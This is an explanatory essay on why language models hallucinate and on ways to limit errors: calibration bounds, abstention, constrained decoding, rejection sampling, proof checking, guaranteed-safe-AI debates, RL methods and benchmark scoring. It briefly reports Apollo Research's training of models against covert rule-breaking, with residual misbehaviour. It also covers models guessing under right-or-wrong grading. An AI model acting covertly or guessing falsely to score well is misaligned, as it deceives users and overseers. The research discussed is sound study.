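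The model can fail the test by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. The test picks each error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes each error it accepts with probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The model rejects a valid statement when it gives that statement too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects have the same total probability in its output as in real text. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and errors make up the rest.

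The formula is easier to follow for a single person whose birthday isn't in the training data. There are 364 possible errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose real text always gives the date.

| Model | 2 × misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses all 365 dates equally often | 1.000 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 1.003 | 1 | below 0 | 1 |
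| Always says "I don't know" | 1.000 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |

The bound is almost exact for the model that guesses evenly. The other two models are as badly calibrated as possible, so the bound doesn't constrain their error rates. One is always wrong and the other is never wrong, so miscalibration doesn't by itself reduce errors.

The same formula covers errors unrelated to rare facts, including those caused by a model's design. A floor of this kind applies only to that design, and a better design can get below it. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two has the same input, "out of", when completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next, however much text it trains on. A model that reads the whole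 sentence doesn't have this problem. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered 1.

### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to examine whether a developer can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration or by collecting more data. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that aren't in the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because everything in the training data is true. Conversely, they prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

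Suppose there are at most K facts, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be one of them. If there are |U| unseen statements, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So any unseen statement the model might produce is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. With 365 million possible statements, of which at most one million are true, this probability is over 99.7 percent.

Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. In the same example, there is a 95 percent chance that at least 94 percent of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. True statements are so rare that a model that spreads its probability over many new statements puts most of it on false ones, and a model that puts all of it on a single new statement has almost certainly picked a false one.

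These bounds don't depend on the size of the training data. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of training statements, and in this example the bound becomes useless after a few hundred. They can remove that term only with an extra assumption. Without it, their bound leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. More data does shrink the missing mass, so a calibrated model tends to produce new statements less often. But as long as it still produces new statements about patternless facts, nearly all of them will be false.

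The word "patternless" matters because the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic or anything else a model can work out. The framework also defines a fact as whatever the source of the training data might contain, so a correct sum that nobody has ever written down would count as a hallucination.

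Das and Srivastava's main experiment is weak evidence about modern chatbots. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then asked a human and four language models whether each new text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the share of new texts. But the test mostly detects gibberish, and a fluent model could pass it while making up every detail.

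### Lowering the floor on purpose

If the floor is the one-off rate minus miscalibration, a developer could try to lower it by worsening the model's calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with models that predict each word from the one before, trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the share of one-offs by changing how often records repeated. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate could stay below the one-off rate because miscalibration also rose.

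Next they kept the one-off rate fixed and gave extra weight to a few records, which made the model overconfident about them. In some cases, extra weight on 312 records, about 6 percent of the training data, halved the hallucination rate. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to every record, because that restored the original proportions.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, small models from 2019, on up to 10,000 invented biographies. In one run with the smallest T5, 27.65 percent of the facts appeared only once. For the last third of training, they repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times, and hallucination in free writing dropped by about 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed roughly level. Without the repetition, accuracy kept slowly improving, but hallucination stayed at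 the higher rate.

In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Doing both didn't help any of the models. So the effect depends on where the extra confidence ends up, as the two badly calibrated models in the birthday table would suggest. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts too often, and other theorems suggest that some loss of variety like this is hard to avoid.

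### Validity and breadth

A model can avoid hallucinating by saying very little. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". Everything it outputs is correct, so it has perfect validity, but it has almost no breadth, the ability to produce the full range of correct outputs.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study validity with a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that the generator knows. The opponent then reveals valid strings one at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any such list, some algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings. But their algorithm loses breadth as it goes. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains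 that the algorithm can't generally identify which language the opponent chose, so it avoids invalid strings by drawing from smaller and smaller sets.

Suppose, for example, that either all positive whole numbers are valid or all but one are. The generator sees only valid examples, so if 17 hasn't appeared yet, it may be forbidden or it may still appear later. For full breadth, the generator has to offer every number it hasn't seen, including the forbidden one if there is one. A cautious generator could offer only new numbers that are larger than the count of examples so far. Once the count passes the forbidden number, this generator never makes another mistake, but it also never offers the smaller numbers that are still missing.

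Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists of candidates, no model from a large class that includes next-token predictors can approach both perfect validity and full breadth as its training data grow. This is because, as with birthdays, true examples don't show which missing statements are false. If the training data also include invalid strings labelled as invalid, a model can achieve both goals for any list of candidates. In the example, labelling 17 as forbidden is enough. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest that feedback on wrong answers, which developers can give during tuning, could be crucial.

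The loss of breadth doesn't have to be total. An algorithm could produce infinitely many valid strings and still cover a vanishing share of the language, just as the powers of ten are a vanishing share of the whole numbers. But *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) presents an algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes and covers a share of the language that stays above zero. That compromise is fine for many products, such as a pharmacy's chatbot, which doesn't have to be able to produce every true sentence about medicine.

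### Ways around the floor and what they cost

Kalai and colleagues state that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the same research, also denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain (decline to answer).

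Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the research, seems to disagree. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), he says that "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible if Vempala means models that stay calibrated. Tuning can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that its 2023 model GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated". They mean that a model's writing shouldn't reproduce the probabilities of real text, in which people state birthdays that the model has no way of knowing.

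A developer therefore has several ways to get below the floor. A model that only memorises its training data, like the one in Suzuki and colleagues' proof, never hallucinates if that data contains no errors, but it can't write anything new.

Looking answers up keeps more of the model's usefulness. If the pharmacy's chatbot takes its maximum doses from a table of 500 medicines, it doesn't matter how often each dose appeared in the training data. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents a system can search as an addition to its training data. The system may still produce statements that are in neither, which may be one reason search doesn't eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, because a program can filter out mistakes by comparing the reply with the document. However, somebody has to keep the table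 correct, and the chatbot still has to respond somehow to questions about medicines that aren't in it.

That answer can be "I don't know". In the birthday example, a model with perfect recall that abstained on every unseen birthday would make no errors. But if people's questions followed the same distribution as the training data, it would leave about 20 percent of them unanswered, a share equal to the missing mass.

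Real models can't reliably identify which questions they will get wrong, so they also decline some that they would have got right. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28 percent of questions to 9 percent, and right answers from 71 percent to 61 percent. With xAI's Grok 4, wrong answers fell from 47 percent to 15 percent, and right answers from 49 percent to 36 percent. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer twice, which a consistency check can't catch.

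## Enforce exactly whatever a machine can check

If a rule is decidable, a program can catch every violation before it reaches a user, whereas asking a model the same question twice catches only some of its mistakes. The simplest way to enforce such a rule is to apply the check while the model writes. Checking finished replies covers more kinds of rule but means discarding drafts that fail. For rules about what software will do, the developer can require a proof along with the software.

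### Masking tokens that would break a format

Suppose a company wants a model to read scanned invoices and enter them in its accounts. The accounting software needs each record in a fixed layout, or schema, with the supplier's name, a currency code (EUR, GBP or USD), and a subtotal, tax and total, each with two decimal places.

The developer turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about which characters may come next. While the model writes a record, a program keeps track of its place in the grammar. Before the model draws each token, the program masks every token that can't lead to a valid record. A token can contain several characters, so the program has to check every character in it. After the label "currency", for example, the model can only start one of the three codes, and after a decimal point it has to write two digits. With this method, called constrained decoding, every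 record that the model has room to finish will fit the schema.

Suppose an invoice charges €1,250.00 plus €250.00 in tax, for a total of €1,500.00. If the model enters 1250.00 as the total, the record fits the schema, but the company underpays by €250. The schema can even cause errors. If a coffee stain covers the total and the schema requires a number, the mask allows only digits, so the model has to make up a number. The developer can fix this by allowing the word "unreadable" in that field.

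The developer could also require the subtotal and tax to add up to the total. A mask can enforce that, because only one total is possible once the model has written the other two amounts. But suppose the model misreads the subtotal as 1,520.00, reads the tax correctly, and is about to write the correct total of 1,500.00. The mask forces it to write 1,770.00 instead, and the record passes. It would be better to let the model finish, then check the sum and throw the record away if the amounts don't add up.

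### Drawing again until a reply passes

Rejection sampling discards replies that fail a check and draws new ones until one passes. It can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished reply, but it can be slow. If 5 percent of drafts pass, the system needs 20 drafts on average. If T is the expected number of drafts, then T = 1 + 0.95T, because the system always makes one draft and has to start again 95 percent of the time. Solving this gives T = 20. The number also varies a lot. The first 20 drafts will all fail 36 percent of the time, and the developer has to allow 90 drafts to bring the chance that none passes below 1 percent.

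An obvious thought is to train the model until it only writes replies that pass. Kim and colleagues call the target the gold distribution. It is what rejection sampling from the original model produces: only permitted replies, in their original proportions. They prove that in general no model that writes token by token can match it in a reasonable running time, if P ≠ NP. (This is the standard assumption that some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method of solving them.)

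Their proof uses a model that writes a puzzle and then a guess at its solution. The puzzle might be a map to colour with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. A program can check a colouring quickly, so rejection sampling leaves only maps with correct colourings. Suppose another model could produce the same distribution without rejecting anything. It writes the map before the colouring, so it must give the map a positive probability if a correct colouring exists and zero if none does. Checking that probability would then be a quick way to find out whether a map has a correct colouring, a problem that is thought to have no quick method.

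The theorem shows that training can't match the gold distribution for some rules, though it can still get close. GUARD, a method from Kim and colleagues, tunes the model towards the gold distribution and then rejects any output that still breaks the rule. If the original model almost never obeys the rule, it produces few good examples to train on, so Kim and colleagues start with a prompt that asks for what the rule requires.

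They also prove a formula for the trade-off:

KL(gold ‖ tuned) = KL(gold ‖ final) − ln(acceptance rate).

KL(p ‖ q) measures how far distribution q is from p, and it is zero if they are the same. "Tuned" is the tuned model's distribution before rejection, and "final" is the distribution of the replies that pass. The first term on the right measures the distortion in what users see. The second measures how much retrying is needed, and it is zero if every draft passes. Neither term can be negative, so tuning the model closer to the gold distribution lowers the upper limit on both.

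In one experiment, Google's small Gemma-2B model had to write 30-token texts containing the word "amazing". At first, one draft in 435 passed. After tuning on 800,000 drafts, 41.6 percent passed, or one in 2.4. The tuning saves as many drafts as it used after about 1,850 texts. In the other experiment, GPT-2 had to give gloomy stories a happy ending, and tuning raised the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 30.6 percent.

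Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, with no training. But the texts were more alike, and "amazing" tended to come near the start. On a measure of shared five-word sequences, prompted texts scored 0.156, compared with 0.040 for the tuned model and 0.032 for the gold distribution. That would matter to someone who wants varied stories, but probably not for invoices.

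The guarantee in the story experiment is only that a sentiment classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a filter can misjudge what people want. Retrying until a draft passes makes such errors more common, especially when the model rarely writes good drafts, because the checker then sees many bad drafts for each good one. Suppose a checker passes every good draft and 1 percent of bad ones. If 5 percent of drafts are good, about 16 percent of the replies that pass are bad. If 99.9 percent of drafts are good, only about one in 100,000 is bad.

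The company can also improve the invoice reader by rejecting any record whose amounts don't add up or don't appear on the page. But if the invoice also lists last month's bill, with €1,100.00 plus €220.00 making €1,320.00, the model can copy those amounts instead, and the record will pass both checks.

### Accepting only work that comes with a proof

Some rules cover everything that software might do, so running it a few times isn't enough to check them. A developer can instead ask the model to write a proof that the software obeys the rule. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq have a small central program, the kernel, which checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

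A model can be very unreliable at writing proofs without doing any harm. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucinations don't matter, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. This is in effect rejection sampling, with the checker's kernel deciding which proofs to accept. If one attempt in 20 is valid, the developer needs about 20 attempts, but no invalid proof gets through as long as the kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Nobody has to read the proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes a proof of 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted it, which makes it much less likely that a bug in one of them let a mistake through.

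The largest use of this on everyday software so far is probably work that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs with fuzz tests, which feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned existing fuzz tests into claims about every input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proofs.

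EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check programmers put in their own code). Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks.

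The proofs apply to compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assume a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Each program runs in a single thread with a fixed memory budget. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, and a library could still return a wrong answer without crashing. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that it couldn't prove safe.

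OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total length as about 180 million lines of Rocq. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Failed proofs were also useful, since in some cases Claude had to repair a library before it could prove anything about it.

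If a proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. But most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firms Zellic and V12 believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running an ordinary x86 program. The firms used AI models guided by human experts.

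### The gap between the specification and what people meant

A sound kernel guarantees that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted, which is easy for some famous results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a statement that fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. A mathematician can check that line and the definitions behind it without reading the rest. This check is necessary even in mathematics. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 didn't state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed.

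With software, the statement to be proved can be long and hard to get right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, they have to decide what "works" means. It might mean that the queue never corrupts memory, or that items leave in the order they arrived. They also have to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but their examples are persuasive.

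One example uses the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A model translating the claim into Lean made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The kernel would correctly accept that proof. In another cited study, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

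The description of the software can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, it essentially reproduced a textbook version of the algorithm from the appendix of a well-known paper. The description passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's actual code. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored close to 100 percent on syntax and around 46 percent on agreement with the real program.

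Developers can test a specification even though they can't prove that it matches their intentions. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Anthropic then ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, which is a measure of the specification's reliability. OpenNET attributes the differences to known edge cases.

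In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the property they proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". A bug report is easy for a person to check because it concerns one case, but a proof covers every case, so one mistake in a definition, the machine model or the prover can undermine all of it. Proving properties of compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

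Carefully proved parts of a system tend to hold up in practice. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* draws on a decade of work on cryptographic software, in which large verified parts stayed free of bugs while bugs repeatedly turned up in the unverified code around them. The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Its developers had verified certain parts and listed some known limitations, but other people later found gaps that weren't on the list.

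The invoice company has the same problem on a small scale. It could have a model write the program that adds up the amounts, with a proof that the sum is right for every list of numbers. But the proof covers only the addition, and the expensive mistakes happen earlier, when the model reads the page.

### Proofs about the network itself

The proofs so far have been about outputs, and they hold no matter how unreliable the network is. Proving something about the network itself is much harder, but it would be more powerful because the proof could cover every prompt without any guard.

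Running a small enough network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. If a network takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest, there are about 17 million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all. With ten numbers, there are more than 10¹⁸. A compact proof avoids most of those runs by using an understanding of how the network works. For example, if someone can show that the network always gives a larger number more weight than a smaller one, and can put an upper bound on how much the smaller ones interfere, they can cover every input by comparing only 4,096 pairs of numbers. However, the proof may establish only a minimum accuracy well below the true one.

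Networks are hard to check because of how they combine simple parts. A common kind of unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever method can skip most combinations in many networks, but the NP-completeness result that Agarwal relies on suggests that no fast method works for all of them.

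Another approach calculates a range for each unit. Suppose the input is between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is one copy minus the other. The output is always zero, but a method that only records that each copy is between 0 and 1 gives the output a range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but not very useful, and ranges tend to get wider with every layer. Better methods track how the units depend on each other, but they require more computation.

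In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro points to a fair amount of work on formally verifying simpler networks. He supports formal verification but agrees that verifying transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, isn't likely to be practical. He prefers to put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network can do any computation, but it must output a solution with a proof that the solution meets a specification, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid.

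### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote with David "davidad" Dalrymple and others, extends the gatekeeper to actions in the physical world. The verifier checks each proposed action against a specification of unacceptable outcomes, using a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions affect the relevant part of the world.

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical tank that must stay below 60 degrees. If the world model can establish that the temperature will stay below 50 under a certain plan, the plan is safe, even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. Ammann, another co-author, calls this kind of bound a sound overapproximation. Like the ranges in a neural network, it can be loose as long as the true value always falls within it.

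One design that Ammann describes pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps, the backup could still bring the tank back to safety, not that the plan is safe forever. If it can't show this, the backup takes over.

Ammann's post answers several critics, including Andrew Dickson, who doubts that the approach can give strong guarantees against major AI threats any time soon. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof couldn't rule out a short circuit. Dickson cites an analysis in which software faults account for only about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

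Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that other safety methods also depend on assumptions about the world and usually leave them unstated. The developer can also watch the tank while the system runs and switch to the backup if the temperature departs from the model's predictions. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, thinks such monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the proof covers what happens if the model is right, and the monitor can catch some of the cases where it isn't. But the commenter has a point that the word "guaranteed" suggests more than a proof that depends on the model being right.

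Dickson also objects that many threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful, someone would apparently have to simulate a virus in a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro replies that nobody proposed such a simulation. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would block all others. A machine can enforce that rule exactly because it only has to compare sequences. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and no proof covers that judgment.

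Some of the disagreement is about how much the proposal promises. Dickson thinks its supporters are promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include a probability of harm, so the verifier only has to show that this probability is low enough. This makes the goal more realistic, but the world model then has to get the probabilities right, or at least not underestimate those of dangerous outcomes.

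Dickson also objects that customers can't tell whether a proof applies to the system they are using, especially over the internet. Cryptography now offers a partial answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that let a company commit to a particular model and then show that each reply came from it. Customers could then rule out a secret substitution. The proofs wouldn't show that a reply is correct or harmless, and they don't help with physical machines, where someone would still have to inspect the wiring.

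The critics and supporters also disagreed about whether AI would reduce the work of verification soon enough to matter. Dickson expected AI to help write proofs, but did not expect it to help soon with modelling the world or specifying what is safe. Ammann expected it to help with all three. The proofs about 123 libraries show that Ammann was right to expect rapid progress in software. But Dickson's distinction has held up fairly well, because Anthropic took its specifications from tests that people had already written, and AI models still often misstate what they are supposed to prove.

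The most important disagreement for chatbots is about scope. The same commenter complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann does limit the claim to areas with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad protection. It is still unclear how much useful work those areas cover. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

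## Lower the error rate by training

Nobody can formally specify safe conversation, so chatbot developers rely mostly on tuning to make failures rarer. Tuning can cut error rates a lot, but ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective as failures become rare. It can also encourage guessing if a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

### How a reward changes probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to training prompts and another program scores them, often a reward model that developers train to predict which replies people prefer. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, scales each adjustment by r − b, where r is the reply's reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt.

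Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that this directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model happens to write that reply during training. Otherwise, the probability falls only indirectly, because other replies become more likely or the model has learned to avoid a similar reply.

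If a model fails once in 100,000 replies, a batch of 10,000 contains 0.1 failures on average, and about 90 percent of batches contain none. If a reply earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, every reply in a batch without failures gets the same reward, so r − b is zero for each reply and the batch doesn't change the model.

In the three-word model, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as much training as the last. Suppose "good" and "fine" earn a reward of 1 and "bad" earns 0. On average, REINFORCE changes each word's score in proportion to the word's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. If "bad" has probability p, the average reward is 1 − p, so the score of "bad" changes in proportion to −p(1 − p), or about −p when p is small. Each step therefore shrinks p by a fraction roughly proportional to p, so 1/p grows at a roughly steady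 rate. Getting from one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000 adds 9,000 to 1/p, and getting to one in 100,000 adds another 90,000.

Real models can do better than this, because training against one bad reply can also make others less likely. Apollo Research describes training two OpenAI models from 2025 against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then testing them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. In rare cases, the models still seriously misbehaved, sometimes without considering their safety rules.

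### Searching for rare failures

If the model rarely fails on its own, the developer can go looking for failures. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to write the bad replies that the main model is still most likely to produce. The second model aims for a distribution in which each reply's probability is proportional to

p × e^(−βr),

where p is the main model's probability of writing the reply, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly to favour bad replies. Suppose β is 1, bad replies have a reward of −5 and good ones have a reward of 5. If the main model fails once in 100,000 replies, about 18 percent of replies in the target distribution are failures. A batch of 10,000 would contain about 1,800 of them instead of 0.1.

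RePULSe gives the main model the usual REINFORCE update and an additional update that directly lowers the probability of the failures the second model has found. The second model also keeps training, because the main model's remaining weaknesses change. Zhao and colleagues train the second model to cover as many kinds of failure as possible, since RePULSe can't directly suppress a kind that this model never produces.

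In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2, a small, older model, had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Outputs this short make it possible to calculate the exact probability that the model produces a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

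Zhao and colleagues then tried models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, with replies of up to 20 and 100 tokens. RePULSe again gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad replies, at least where bad replies were already fairly rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack. RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model because it used the other half of its samples for the second model.

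These results are promising, but they come from small models, and the larger experiments counted a reply as bad if the reward model gave it a very low score. The same reward model had supplied the training signal, so the experiments show that the models wrote fewer replies that this reward model scores very low. People might have judged some of the replies differently. The method also works best when ordinary training has almost stopped helping. When the models were still improving, standard methods with twice as many passes through the data did far better.

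Zhao and colleagues expect more difficulty with models that start out well trained, because the second model then has few failures to learn from. The leading developers would be starting from such models. They would also have to keep the second model secure, because it is trained to be harmful.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Better sampling doesn't help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing after tuning because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

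Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain. In general, with confidence c and a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, a guess averages c − k(1 − c), which is positive when c is above k/(1 + k).

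| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence | Guessing pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 75% |

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 300, while the second guesses and gets 30 percent of them right. Without a penalty, the second model wins 790 to 700, despite making 210 false statements. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second model's score drops to 580 and the first model wins.

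Using right-or-wrong grading as the training reward creates the same incentive to guess. "I don't know" always scores 0, which is below the average reward if any guesses succeed, so REINFORCE makes it less likely. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. They think adding a few special tests for hallucination won't be enough, because developers will still compete on the main ones.

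The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Benchmark scores influence which methods and models developers choose, but they aren't necessarily the training reward. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that tuning reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A penalty discourages a guess only if the model's confidence in it is low. A model with 95 percent confidence in a wrong date will give that date under every penalty in the table.

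### Error rates in late 2026

Some testers now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* is a test by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lower a model's score but refusals do not, and a score of zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

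The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, answering 79 percent of the questions correctly for a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12 percent wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent.

But Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by only the questions it didn't get right, including those it declined or partly answered. Fable's rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or more than half. The lowest rate on the list is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

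The error rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator, as two hypothetical models illustrate. Model A has roughly the same results as Fable, while Model B can answer few questions correctly and usually abstains on the rest.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 100 |
| Wrong | 120 | 36 |
| Declined | 90 | 864 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 4% |
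| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 3.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 13% | 26% |

Model B has by far the lower hallucination rate, but when it does answer, it is wrong twice as often. This problem also occurs in practice. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. The rate measures how well a model avoids answering when it would be wrong, but customers also need to know how often the answers they receive are wrong.

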